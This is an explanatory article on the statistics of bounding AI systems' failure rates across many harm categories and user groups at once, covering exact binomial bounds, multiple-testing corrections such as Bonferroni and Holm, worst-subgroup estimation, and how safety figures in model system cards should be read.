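# Bounding failure rates for many harm categories and user groups at once

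## What is claimed when many failure rates are bounded at once?

Bounding many failure rates at once means showing, from a limited number of tests, that an AI system fails rarely in each of several categories, not just on average. The problem comes up whenever a developer tests a system before release and sorts the results by type of harm, user group or type of task. For example, a chatbot might be tested with prompts about weapons, fraud and self-harm, and a regulator or customer may want a separate assurance about each. The statistics behind a single assurance are old and simple, but the problem becomes harder when somebody wants to rely on twelve or two hundred assurances together.

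A system's failure rate in a category is the probability that it fails on a test case drawn at random from that category. A category is any slice of test cases that gets its own failure rate, such as a type of harm or a type of task; a slice that consists of people is called a group. An evaluator has to infer the failure rate from a count, say 2 failures in 600 prompts, by working out which rates could plausibly have produced it. The prompts should come from a holdout set, meaning cases that were not used to build or tune the system, because a developer can eliminate failures on familiar cases without changing the rate on new ones. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) searches for instructions that make a language model better at filtering out attacks. It uses one portion of its data to generate candidate instructions, another to certify them, and a third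 for the final evaluation.

The limit and the confidence are both percentages and are easy to mix up. The limit is the failure rate that a category must stay below, for example 1%, and the evaluator sets it in advance. The confidence, for example 95%, is how often the statistical method gets the answer right. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing control policies trained by reinforcement learning, makes the same distinction between the limit, which reflects how much risk is tolerable in deployment, and the confidence, which reflects how much uncertainty a finite sample leaves. The upper bound is a number computed from the test results that is at least as large as the true failure rate with the stated confidence.

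### The exact bound for one category

Suppose the system fails on *k* of *n* independent test cases, and the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of error (α = 0.05). For any candidate failure rate *p*, the binomial distribution gives the probability of seeing *k* failures or fewer. That probability shrinks as *p* grows. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which it has shrunk to exactly α:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}=\alpha$$

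Any rate above the bound would produce a result this good less than one time in twenty. Clopper and Pearson published this method, now named after them, in 1934. By construction, the test has at most a 5% chance of returning a count so low that the bound falls below the true rate, whatever that rate is. The 95% is therefore a property of the method over repeated tests, not the probability that this particular system is safe.

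Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, recommends this bound over the common practice of reporting the observed rate plus or minus two standard deviations. That practice is unreliable for safety testing, where tests often find no failures. With zero failures, the estimated standard deviation is also zero, so the interval contains only 0%, even though a few hundred prompts without a failure cannot show that the true rate is zero.

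With zero failures the equation reduces to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = α, and the upper bound is

$$1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

For 299 clean prompts this gives 1 − 0.05^(1/299) = 0.997%, so the evaluator can put the failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. With 298 clean prompts the bound is just above 1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, also arrives at 299, and works out the bound for AdvBench, a public set of 520 adversarial prompts. A model that fails on none of them has a failure rate of at most 0.57% on prompts of that kind, at the same confidence. But 520 prompts are far too few to test a limit of 0.1%, because a model that fails exactly that often would still pass all of them 59% of the time.

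The zero-failure bound is very close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand proposed in 1983 for medical studies in which nothing had gone wrong. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. The approximation is good even for small samples. At *n* = 20 it gives 15%, while the exact bound is 14%.

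The 3 in the rule of three applies only at 95% confidence. In general the numerator is −ln α, which is about 4.6 at 99%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* therefore prefers a general formula that lets researchers set their own α. Being able to choose α matters a good deal when there are many categories, because the usual corrections require more than 95% confidence for each bound.

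A test that finds no failures also gives no lower bound above zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies Clopper-Pearson intervals to a language model's probability of harmful output. Where no sampled output was harmful, the lower bound was zero, so the true rate could be anything from zero to the upper bound.

### From a bound to a certificate

An evaluator who has a limit for a category's failure rate usually wants a yes-or-no answer about whether the rate is below it, and a hypothesis test can give one. The null hypothesis, which is kept unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it, is that the failure rate is at or above the limit. If the test rejects it, the evaluator issues a certificate, which is a statement that the failure rate is below the limit. The certificate is false if the rate is in fact at or above the limit. *Learn then Test*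 (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) uses the same construction to choose safe settings for a machine learning model. The null hypothesis for each setting is that its risk exceeds the tolerated level, and rejecting it means concluding that the setting keeps the risk within that level.

The null hypothesis is that a category's failure rate is too high, so the tests must provide evidence that it is acceptable. A category with too few tests gets no certificate, however good the system is.

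The evaluator computes a p-value, which is the probability of seeing this few failures or fewer if the failure rate were exactly at the limit. The calculation uses the limit because any higher rate would make so few failures even less likely. The evaluator issues the certificate if the p-value is at or below 0.05, which happens exactly when the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is at or below the limit.

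In the twelve-category example, a developer tests a system in 12 harm categories with 600 independent prompts in each. The limit on the failure rate is 1%, and the confidence level is 95%. Six categories show no failures, three show one each, and the other three show 2, 3 and 9. The following results consider each category on its own.

| Failures in 600 prompts | Number of categories | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | p-value against the 1% limit |
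|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0% | 0.50% | 0.0024 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.17% | 0.79% | 0.017 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.33% | 1.05% | 0.061 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50% | 1.29% | 0.15 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.50% | 2.60% | 0.92 |

Nine categories would be certified if each were tested alone. The category with two failures narrowly misses, although its observed rate is a third of the limit, because 600 prompts are too few to rule out a 1% failure rate after two failures. This miss is not evidence that the category is dangerous. The category with nine failures is not provably over the limit either, since a system with a failure rate of exactly 1% would produce nine or more failures in 600 prompts about 15% of the time.

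### Why separate 95% bounds do not hold together

The calculation can be repeated for each subset of the data. In drug safety, for instance, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes using the rule of three for subgroups as well, to get upper limits on side effects by age and gender. Each limit is correct with 95% confidence, but that confidence does not extend to all the limits being correct at once.

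Suppose an evaluator computes 20 independent bounds and each has a 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰ = 0.36, so the chance that at least one is wrong is 64%. For 12 bounds, it is 46%. Bland (2004), in *Multiple significance tests and the Bonferroni correction*, does the same calculation for 20 significance tests in medicine and notes that the expected number of errors is one.

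These figures assume that every bound is wrong as often as its 5% allowance permits. In practice, the exact method's error rate is often lower because failure counts are whole numbers. With 600 prompts and a 1% limit, an evaluator working at the 5% level certifies a category that shows 0 or 1 failures. A category with a true failure rate of exactly 1% shows so few only 1.7% of the time. If all twelve categories had true rates of exactly 1%, the chance of at least one false certificate would be about 19%. That is well below 46% but still nearly four times the 5% that a reader of "95% confidence" would expect, and the results would not show which certificate was false.

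### Four different claims

"We tested twelve categories at 95% confidence" could mean at least four things:

1. A bound for one category named in advance. The evaluator picks fraud before seeing any results and concludes that the system fails on less than 1% of fraud prompts. An ordinary 95% bound is enough.

2. Bounds for all categories, correct together. The evaluator publishes twelve upper bounds, possibly all different, with 95% confidence that not one of them is too low. Statisticians call these simultaneous bounds.

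3. One statement that every category is below a common figure, such as "the failure rate is below 1% in all twelve categories". A single category at or above 1% makes the whole statement false.

4. A list of certified categories of which few are wrong. The evaluator issues, say, nine certificates and accepts that an occasional one may be false, provided the expected share of false ones stays small.

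Simultaneous bounds give a reader the most freedom, because the reader may look through all twelve, pick whichever one matters, and rely on it even though the results guided the choice. A 95% bound for one category named in advance, such as fraud, holds only for that category and does not apply to whichever category turned out to look best. The simplest way to get simultaneous bounds is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% allowance for error among the categories. When certificates are based on simultaneous bounds, the probability that at least one of them is false, called the family-wise error rate, is at most 5%.

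Claiming that every category is below a common figure carries a different risk from stating simultaneous bounds, because the evaluator makes only one claim that could be wrong. If the evidence falls short in any category, the evaluator makes no claim at all, even about categories with no observed failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) includes a preregistered claim of this form. It applies one threshold, 0.00286%, to every new type of failure, for a sample of about 700,000. The researchers would draw the conclusion only if no new type appeared ten or more times. They also had to assume that there were at most ten new types and that their search would find any type that common.

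A list with few errors gives the weakest guarantee of the four about any particular category. The evaluator controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false certificates among those issued. Such a list can help evaluators decide where to test next. It is less informative for someone who uses the system in only one of the listed categories, because the error is controlled across the list and not for that category.

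When a developer publishes twelve separate 95% bounds, each one supports a claim about a single category. Readers will tend to assume that all twelve hold together with 95% confidence, which the separate tests do not establish.

### What every bound takes for granted

All of these calculations rest on four assumptions, and corrections for the number of categories do not repair any of them.

Test cases within a category must be independent. Langford describes independent sampling as the only assumption in his framework that nobody can verify, and it is often doubtful for safety benchmarks, because their authors write many prompts from a few templates. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics. If each template produces *m* prompts and their outcomes have correlation ρ, a sample of *n* prompts is equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent cases. At 25 prompts per template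 and a correlation of 0.1, the 600 prompts in one category of the twelve-category example would be equivalent to about 176. Kaur warns that using this number in an exact bound gives only a rough guide, but 176 cases with no failures give an upper bound of about 1.7%, so even a category with no failures would lose its certificate.

The unit of counting also matters. Kaur discusses the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic reported harmful responses on 4 of 328 held-out prompts after sampling five responses to each. These figures support a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that lead to harmful responses. They do not give the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

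Grading must also be correct. Kaur notes that the scoring rule defines what counts as a failure, so the same model has a higher failure rate under a stricter judge. If a grader misses half of all failures, a bound of 0.5% on the failures it catches is a bound of 1% on all failures.

The evaluator must fix the categories before seeing the results. Bland recounts a 1980 exercise in which Lee and colleagues randomly split the records of 1,073 heart patients into two imaginary treatment groups. Survival did not differ overall. But among patients with three diseased vessels and an abnormal heart contraction, survival differed significantly between the groups, and a doctor could easily have explained why the better treatment helped the sickest patients most. With six subgroups and no real difference in any of them, a spurious significant difference turns up about 26% of the time.

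Finally, the test prompts must come from the population that the claim is about. Kaur notes that a clean result on one distribution of prompts does not bound the failure rate on another unless some further assumption links the two. When Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, the benchmark prompts were more similar in wording to one another (0.18 on average) than to the real queries (0.057). Those queries represent ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble the prompts of actual attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

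## Does a low overall failure rate protect every category and group?

A low overall failure rate is an average, so it limits the failure rate in a category only to the extent that the category is common. A developer who publishes only the overall rate needs just one bound, which avoids the problem of keeping many bounds correct at once.

Suppose a set of categories covers every case without overlap. Write *w* for a category's share of all cases and *r* for its failure rate. The overall failure rate *R* is the sum of the categories' rates, each weighted by its share:

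$$R=\sum_g w_g r_g$$

No term in this sum is negative, so no single term can exceed the total. Dividing by the share then gives a ceiling for each category:

$$r_g\le\frac{R}{w_g}$$

The same ceiling applies to groups that overlap, because an evaluator can always split the population into one group and everybody else.

A system with an overall failure rate of 0.1% fails 1,000 times in a million requests. A group that sends 2% of those requests sends 20,000, so if all 1,000 failures fall on this group, its failure rate is 5%. A group that sends 0.05% of the requests sends only 500, and the system could fail on all of them without using up more than half of the 1,000 failures. If a group's share of requests is at or below the overall failure rate, its own failure rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

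An evaluator who knows only the overall rate and the group's share cannot lower these ceilings, because a system could have exactly these rates.

The ceiling is useful for large groups. At an overall failure rate of 0.1%, every group with a share above 10% has a failure rate below 1%. An evaluator who knows the shares can also divide a 95% upper bound on the overall rate by each share to get an upper bound for each group. If the overall bound is correct, all the group bounds are correct too.

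Using the overall failure rate to bound a small group's rate takes far more test cases than testing the group directly. To show that a group with a 2% share of the cases fails less than 1% of the time, the evaluator would have to show that the overall rate is below 0.02%, which takes about 15,000 cases without a failure. About 300 of those would come from the group, and 299 cases from the group without a failure would have been enough to show the same thing.

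### The average in the twelve-category example

The twelve-category example has 17 failures in 7,200 prompts, an overall rate of 0.24%. Treating all the prompts as one sample gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.35%, which is below the 1% limit. But one category accounts for 9 of the 17 failures and has an observed rate of 1.5%. The other eleven together have a rate of 0.12%.

Each category has a one-twelfth share, so the overall bound of 0.35% only shows that no category fails more than about 4.2% of the time, which is too high to certify any category at a 1% limit. The worst category's own 600 prompts support a tighter bound of 2.60%.

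The 0.24% also depends on the developer's decision to write 600 prompts for every category. Real users will not divide their requests evenly. If 40% of real requests fell in the worst category and the rest were spread evenly across the others, the observed rates would give an overall failure rate of 0.67%. If only one request in a thousand fell in the worst category, the overall rate would be 0.12%. Without changing the system, the developer could also halve the reported figure by adding 7,200 easy prompts on which the system never fails.

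An overall score can improve because the system got better or because the mix of prompts changed. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations that somebody built.

The same problem affects data about people. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) cites a finding that fewer than 5% of participants were non-white across more than 10,000 cancer trials funded by the US National Cancer Institute. A harm could therefore be more than twenty times as common among non-white participants as in the trials overall. The average would also give these patients much less weight than their share of the American population.

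### The group made of the failures

If people may define groups however they like, any system that fails at all has a 100% failure rate on some group. That group consists of all the cases on which the system failed, and its share of all cases equals the overall failure rate.

Larger groups can be built the same way by adding successful cases to the failures. If the overall failure rate is 0.1%, a group containing all the failures and enough successes to make up 2% of cases fails 5% of the time, which is the ceiling from the formula. A minimum group size therefore achieves little on its own. It excludes the tiny group made only of failures, but the worst remaining group still fails at the ceiling rate, which the evaluator could have calculated from the overall rate.

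It helps to define groups only by attributes that exist before the system responds, such as a user's age or a prompt's topic, but this is not enough if the attributes are very detailed. If the exact wording of a prompt counts as an attribute, almost every case is its own group, and somebody can again pick out the ones that failed.

An evaluator can get a useful guarantee in two ways. One is to fix a short list of groups in advance, as in the twelve-category example. The other is to choose a few attributes and a minimum size, and then to cover every group that fits. (There are formal impossibility results for unrestricted groups, which come up later with groups chosen after seeing the results.)

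### The worst group above a given size

Li and colleagues choose attributes and a minimum group size, because people often cannot list the disadvantaged groups beforehand when the trouble may lie in a combination of attributes. Suppose young and old users of two nationalities make up four groups of equal size. If the system fails 2% of the time for young users of the first nationality and old users of the second, and never for the others, then the failure rate is 1% for the young, for the old and for each nationality. Comparing users by age alone or by nationality alone would therefore show no difference.

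As a real example, Li and colleagues used a model that predicts the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from genetic, demographic and clinical data. When they looked at age and race together instead of separately, the model's error varied significantly between the combined groups.

The method evaluates the highest average loss among all groups that the chosen attributes define and that make up at least a share *s* of the population. Loss can be any measure of error. For a pass-fail test, the average loss is the failure rate.

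Let μ(*z*) be the failure rate among cases with attributes *z*. To find the worst group, sort the cases by μ, start with the highest, and keep adding cases until they make up a share *s*. No other group of that size can have a higher average, because swapping a member for somebody outside would replace a higher rate with one that is equal or lower. The worst group's failure rate is then

$$W_s=\frac{1}{s}\int_0^s q(t)\,dt$$

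where *q*(*t*) is the value of μ at the point where the sorted cases reach a share *t*. This is an average over the tail of the distribution. Finance uses the same quantity, under the name conditional value-at-risk, for the average loss in the worst few percent of outcomes.

The twelve-category example is a simple case in which harm category is the only attribute. The table treats the observed rates as the true rates, ignoring sampling error. A group here can be any mixture of categories, or part of a single category.

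| Minimum share of all prompts | Failure rate of the worst group | Ceiling from the overall rate alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.50% | 23.6% |
| One category in twelve | 1.50% | 2.83% |
| Two in twelve | 1.00% | 1.42% |
| Three in twelve | 0.78% | 0.94% |
| Six in twelve | 0.47% | 0.47% |
| All prompts | 0.24% | 0.24% |

Results by category lower the ceiling most for small groups. With a minimum share of 1%, the ceiling falls from 23.6% to 1.5%. The two columns are equal when the minimum share is half of all prompts, because six categories contain all the failures.

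The 1.5% figure for small groups holds only because the calculation treats all prompts within a category alike. If the nine failures in the worst category all came from prompts in one language, the table would not show it, because language is not one of the attributes. Adding language as an attribute would expose this, but it would also spread the same 7,200 prompts over many more combinations.

Li and colleagues suggest basing the minimum share on a real group that the evaluator wants to protect. In the warfarin data, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up 5% of the sample, so a minimum share of 5% covers that group and every other group at least as large.

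Alternatively, the evaluator can fix the highest acceptable loss and report the smallest share of users at which even the worst group of that size stays within it. Li and colleagues call this share a "certificate of robustness". It describes the whole system, unlike the certificates for single categories in the twelve-category example. A small share is better because performance is then acceptable even for small groups. A share of 60% would mean that the system could be unacceptable for a majority of its users. In the table, with a highest acceptable failure rate of 1%, the share is one sixth.

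### Estimating the worst group from test results

The twelve-category example has 600 results for each value of the attribute. But when the attributes are exact age, race and prompt length, nearly every case is unique, so the evaluator sees only one pass or fail for each and can't observe a failure rate. Sorting the cases by their observed results would just put the failures in one group again.

Li and colleagues get around this by splitting the test data in two:

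1. On one part, they train a model to predict the loss from the chosen attributes. Any standard machine learning method will do.
2. On the other part, they use this model to predict the loss for each case, and average the predictions over the worst share *s*.

The predictions will be somewhat wrong, so the method also corrects for the difference between predicted and observed losses among the selected cases. For a pass-or-fail test, the corrected figure is close to the actual failure rate among the fresh cases that the prediction model selected as the riskiest.

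With this correction, the estimate's error can shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, the usual rate, even when the prediction model improves more slowly. Li and colleagues also prove that having many attributes hurts the estimate only insofar as it makes losses harder to predict on new data, so an evaluator can use complex attributes, such as a description of the input in ordinary language. They use CLIP, a model that relates images to text, to illustrate how the method can help choose a robust model before deployment.

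The prediction model is the weak point. If it fails to find the people for whom the system works badly, the cases it selects will have a lower failure rate than the true worst group, and the estimate will be too optimistic. Li and colleagues derive upper confidence bounds that allow for prediction error, but failures that are both rare and concentrated in a small group will be hard for any model to learn from a few thousand tests. In the twelve-category example, an even split would leave the prediction model only about eight failures to learn from.

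### Averages and categories in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a language model released in July, gives both an overall figure and results for some individual categories. On single harmful requests, the model gave a harmless response, one that did not help with the requested harm, 96.34% of the time. The requests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages, or 112 combinations. If every combination had the same number of prompts, the model could have failed on every prompt in four of them and still reached 96.34%, provided it almost never failed in the rest. There is no sign that failures were this concentrated, but the overall figure does not rule it out.

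The table shows results through the API, the interface for developers, without a system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model). The last column covers Claude Fable 5.1, for which Anthropic published a card in September.

| Test | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single requests, all 16 areas | 96.34% (± 0.16) | 94.67% (± 0.73) |
| Single requests, child safety | 100% | 99.90% (± 0.15) |
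| Single requests, suicide and self-harm | 99.28% (± 0.20) | 99.30% (± 0.34) |
| Single requests, disordered eating | 96.89% (± 0.56) | 95.69% (± 0.96) |
| Conversations, child safety | 86% (± 4) | 84% (± 6) |
| Conversations, suicide and self-harm | 69% (± 9) | 60% (± 14) |

The figures for conversations measure something different from those for single requests, so the 69% is not part of the 96.34%. In the conversation tests, another model plays a user who follows a script written by policy experts, and the tested model succeeds only if it behaves appropriately throughout. Because the standard for success changed along with the length, the difference between 99.28% and 69% on suicide and self-harm does not measure how much worse the model gets in long conversations.

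Anthropic grades each category's conversations against a separate rubric and warns against comparing scores across categories. We therefore can't conclude from Opus 5's 86% on child safety and 69% on self-harm that it handles child safety better. Comparing two models within one category makes more sense, but the ranges around 69% and 60% overlap, so that difference could be due to chance.

In the single-request tests, Opus 5 failed on 3.66% of requests overall, but on only 3.11% of those about disordered eating, 0.72% of those about suicide and self-harm, and none of those about child safety. At least one other area must therefore have a failure rate above the average. Anthropic attributes the model's slight decline from recent models mainly to illegal substances and disordered eating, but it gives no separate single-request figure for illegal substances.

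Fable 5.1's overall harmless rate was 1.67 percentage points lower than Opus 5's, and Anthropic attributes most of that difference to illegal substances. If the 16 areas had equal numbers of prompts, the rate in that area would have been more than 13 points lower. Anthropic says its grading is deliberately strict, and that many of the responses it counted as failures discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. The overall rate was 99.53% on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, where the model runs with a system prompt.

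According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, the model had a slightly lower overall rate on single requests than Opus 5, again mainly because of illegal substances. A card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviews it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

*Section 8*, part of an online summary of the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, lists an overall harmless rate of 97.84% and a failure rate above 25% on illegal and controlled substances. Rearranging the ceiling formula shows that both can be true if the category is small. With 2.16% of all requests failing, a category that fails at least a quarter of the time can make up at most about 8.6% of the prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 had failed less than 5% of the time in the same category, so the failure rate there rose by more than 20 percentage points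 between the two models, while the overall harmless rate fell by 1.4 percentage points.

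## What does it cost to make every category's bound hold together?

An average can hide a high failure rate in one category, so an evaluator who wants assurance about twelve categories needs twelve bounds that all hold at once. With a 1% limit on the failure rate, each category then needs 546 prompts without a failure, instead of the 299 needed to bound one category alone.

The price is this low because of the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. To prove it, let *N* be the number of events *A*₁, …, *A*ₖ that happen. Whenever at least one happens, *N* is at least 1, so the probability of that cannot exceed the average value of *N*:

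$$P(\text{at least one } A_i)=P(N\ge 1)\le E[N]=\sum_{i=1}^{K}P(A_i)$$

The chance that at least one of *K* upper bounds is too low is at most the sum of their individual chances of being too low. If the evaluator computes each bound at an error level of α/*K* instead of α, that sum is at most α. This is the Bonferroni correction. With twelve categories and α = 5%, each bound can have at most a 1 in 240 chance of being too low, so each needs about 99.58% confidence.

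The proof doesn't assume that the categories are independent, because the average number of wrong bounds is the sum of each bound's probability of being wrong, however the errors are related. If two bounds tend to be wrong at the same time, the chance that at least one is wrong gets smaller. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, gives the lack of an independence assumption as one reason for the method's popularity. An evaluator can therefore use the method even when the same users appear in several groups, but the test cases within each category must still be independent.

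### The price in prompts

A category with no failures in *n* prompts gets a bound below the limit *L* if (1 − *L*)ⁿ is at most α/*K*. Solving for *n* gives

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(K/\alpha)}{-\ln(1-L)}\approx\frac{\ln K+\ln(1/\alpha)}{L}$$

The number of categories enters only through its logarithm. For a 1% limit and 95% confidence overall, the requirements are:

| Categories | Error level for each | Prompts per category, no failures | Prompts in total |
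|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 299 | 299 |
| 12 | 0.42% | 546 | 6,552 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 757 | 75,700 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 986 | 986,000 |

If a system fails on at least 1% of prompts in a category, each extra prompt multiplies its chance of passing with no failures by 0.99 or less, so about 69 extra prompts halve that chance. Doubling the number of categories halves the chance of error allowed for each one, so each category needs about 69 more prompts. The total for 1,000 categories is nearly a million prompts, but 299,000 of those would be needed even without correcting for the number of categories.

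The correction is a bigger problem when the evaluator cannot collect more data. In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) studied an AI system that silences false heart alarms in intensive care, and wanted to show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of the silenced alarms were genuine. They tested candidate settings of one system instead of categories, but the arithmetic is the same. With 885 candidates, a setting that silenced no genuine alarms would have needed at least 191 silenced alarms to pass. When they chose settings on one part of the data and certified them on another, they found an acceptable setting in only 1 of 15 runs. Using the first part to choose the list of candidates as well raised this to 8 of 15. An evaluator with a fixed number of test cases also has a reason to leave out categories that nobody needs.

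### The corrected bounds in the twelve-category example

With 600 prompts in each category, the correction changes the bounds as follows:

| Failures | Number of categories | Bound on its own | Bound with correction | Below the 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.50% | 0.91% | Yes |
| 1 | 3 | 0.79% | 1.27% | No |
| 2 | 1 | 1.05% | 1.57% | No |
| 3 | 1 | 1.29% | 1.86% | No |
| 9 | 1 | 2.60% | 3.35% | No |

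The evaluator can certify the six categories that had no failures. The three with one failure each could have been certified if tested alone, but not when all the bounds must hold together.

### Šidák's version

If the categories' results are independent, the evaluator can calculate the chance that all bounds are correct exactly, instead of relying on the union bound. When each bound is wrong with probability *c*, all *K* are right with probability (1 − *c*)ᴷ. Setting this to 1 − α gives Šidák's error level:

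$$c=1-(1-\alpha)^{1/K}$$

For twelve categories, Šidák's level is 0.427%, compared with 0.417% under Bonferroni. With a 1% limit, each category then needs 543 clean prompts instead of 546, and the saving never exceeds three prompts per category, however many categories there are. Hemerik also warns that Šidák's level can be too lenient when results are negatively correlated, so there is little reason to use it.

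### Holm's and Hochberg's procedures

An evaluator who only wants certificates, and not a bound for each category, can do better. Bonferroni compares every p-value with α/*K*. Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, showed that the threshold can rise as the evaluator issues certificates:

1. Sort the categories from the smallest p-value to the largest.
2. Compare the smallest p-value with α/*K*. If it is larger, stop without certifying anything.
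3. Otherwise certify that category and compare the next p-value with α/(*K* − 1), the one after that with α/(*K* − 2), and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold.

To see why this is safe, suppose *M* categories are really at or above the limit. By the union bound, there is at least a 95% chance that all their p-values exceed α/*M*. When Holm's procedure reaches the first of these categories, all *M* are still on the list, so the threshold is at most α/*M* and the procedure stops.

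Holm's procedure never certifies fewer categories than Bonferroni, and it needs no extra assumptions. It helps most when many categories pass easily. In Holm's example of ten tests, four effects are very strong, two are moderate and four are absent. Bonferroni detects both moderate effects 43.9% of the time, and Holm's procedure detects both 56.5% of the time. *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate* proves that raising any of Holm's thresholds would break the guarantee for some kinds of dependence.

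*A sharper Bonferroni procedure for multiple tests of significance* (Hochberg, 1988) uses the same thresholds but starts with the largest p-value. If that p-value is at most α, the evaluator certifies every category. If not, the evaluator compares the second largest with α/2, the third largest with α/3, and so on. The evaluator stops at the first p-value that meets its threshold, then certifies the category it belongs to and every category with a smaller p-value.

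In the twelve-category example, Bonferroni, Holm and Hochberg all certify the same six categories. They differ in a variant with no failures in eight categories, one failure in each of three, and nine in the last:

| Position in order | Failures | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 0 | 0.0024 | 0.0042 rising to 0.0100 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.0170 | 0.0125 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.0170 | 0.0167 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.0170 | 0.0250 |
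| 12 | 9 | 0.92 | 0.0500 |

Bonferroni and Holm's procedure each certify eight categories. Holm's stops at position 9 because the p-value there, 0.0170, is above the threshold of 0.0125. Hochberg's procedure starts with the largest p-value. It skips the category with nine failures, then certifies eleven categories because the p-value at position 11, 0.0170, is below the threshold of 0.0250.

The difference comes from how the two procedures test combinations of categories. Hemerik proves that Holm's procedure is equivalent to certifying a category only after ruling out every combination of bad categories that includes it. Here it cannot rule out that the last four categories are all bad, because it uses only the smallest p-value in each combination. Hochberg's procedure is based on a test by Simes, in which several fairly good results together can also be evidence against a combination. If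 all four categories had failure rates of exactly 1%, the chance that at least three of them would show one failure or none is about 1 in 50,000.

Using joint evidence in this way requires an assumption about dependence. Simes proved that the test works for independent results, and *On the Simes inequality and its generalization* (2008) covers forms of positive dependence under which Hochberg's procedure is also valid. The FDA, the US drug regulator, warns in its guidance for companies, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), that Hochberg's procedure usually works for positively correlated results but can fail for negatively correlated ones. Categories that do not overlap, each with its own independent prompts, meet the independence condition. Holm's procedure is safer when the evaluator does not know how the results are related.

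Neither procedure gives tighter bounds. Holm pointed out that the stepwise method cannot produce smaller confidence sets than Bonferroni. Some bounds do match Holm's certificates, but according to *Informative Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Graphical Test Procedures* (2024), they are informative for the certified categories only if every category is certified. Otherwise, they only repeat that a certified category's failure rate is below 1%, whereas the Bonferroni bound for a clean category is 0.91%. According to Schultzberg's *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026), Spotify supports only Bonferroni on its platform for product experiments because Bonferroni gives consistent numerical intervals for every measure.

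### Dividing the error budget unequally

The union bound only requires the error levels to add up to α, so they need not be equal. An evaluator can give a larger share of α to a category that is hard to test. Hartog and Lei (2026) prove the weighted version with the same argument in *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values*.

Suppose one of the twelve categories covers scams in a language with few qualified graders, and the developer can afford only 400 prompts for it. Under an equal division of the 5% budget, 400 prompts without a failure give a bound of 1.36%, which is above the 1% limit for a certificate. If the evaluator gives this category 1.8 percentage points of the budget, the bound falls just below 1%. The other eleven categories share the remaining 3.2 points, or about 0.29 each, so each needs 582 prompts without a failure instead of 546. Each has 600, so a result with no failures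 is still enough for a certificate, with a bound of 0.97% instead of 0.91%.

The evaluator can also demand stronger evidence for a severe harm. If a weapons category gets only 0.1 percentage points of the allowed error probability, its bound holds with 99.9% confidence and it needs 688 clean prompts. The other categories then need 539 each. Demanding stronger evidence for severe harms conflicts with requiring fewer prompts where testing is hard if the most severe category is also the hardest to test.

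The evaluator has to fix the shares before seeing the results, or they could shift the budget to whichever categories had narrowly missed. The FDA suggests basing the shares on clinical importance or the likelihood of success, among other factors. Holm's procedure also has a weighted version, in which the remaining categories share the budget in proportion to their weights.

Unequal shares also help when nobody knows how many categories there will be. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) describes a rule that gives half the budget to the first test, a quarter to the second, and so on. Under this rule, each new category needs about 69 more clean prompts than the one before, and the twelfth needs 1,126. Shares that shrink in proportion to 1/*j*² for the *j*th category would reduce the number for the twelfth to 843.

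### Testing in a fixed order

An evaluator can avoid dividing the 5% error budget among the categories by ranking them in advance. The evaluator tests them in that order, each at the full 5% level, certifies each one that passes, and stops at the first that fails. A false certificate is possible only if the first category whose failure rate is too high passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

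The number of categories certified depends heavily on their order. In the twelve-category example, nine categories have p-values below 0.05. The evaluator certifies all nine if they come first, three more than with Bonferroni, but certifies none if the category with nine failures comes first. With a random order, the evaluator certifies an average of 2.25 categories.

The FDA gives an example in which the first p-value is 0.59 and the second is 0.001. The second result would be convincing under Bonferroni, but it doesn't count when the tests follow a fixed order, because the first test failed. Testing past a failure would again allow too many false conclusions.

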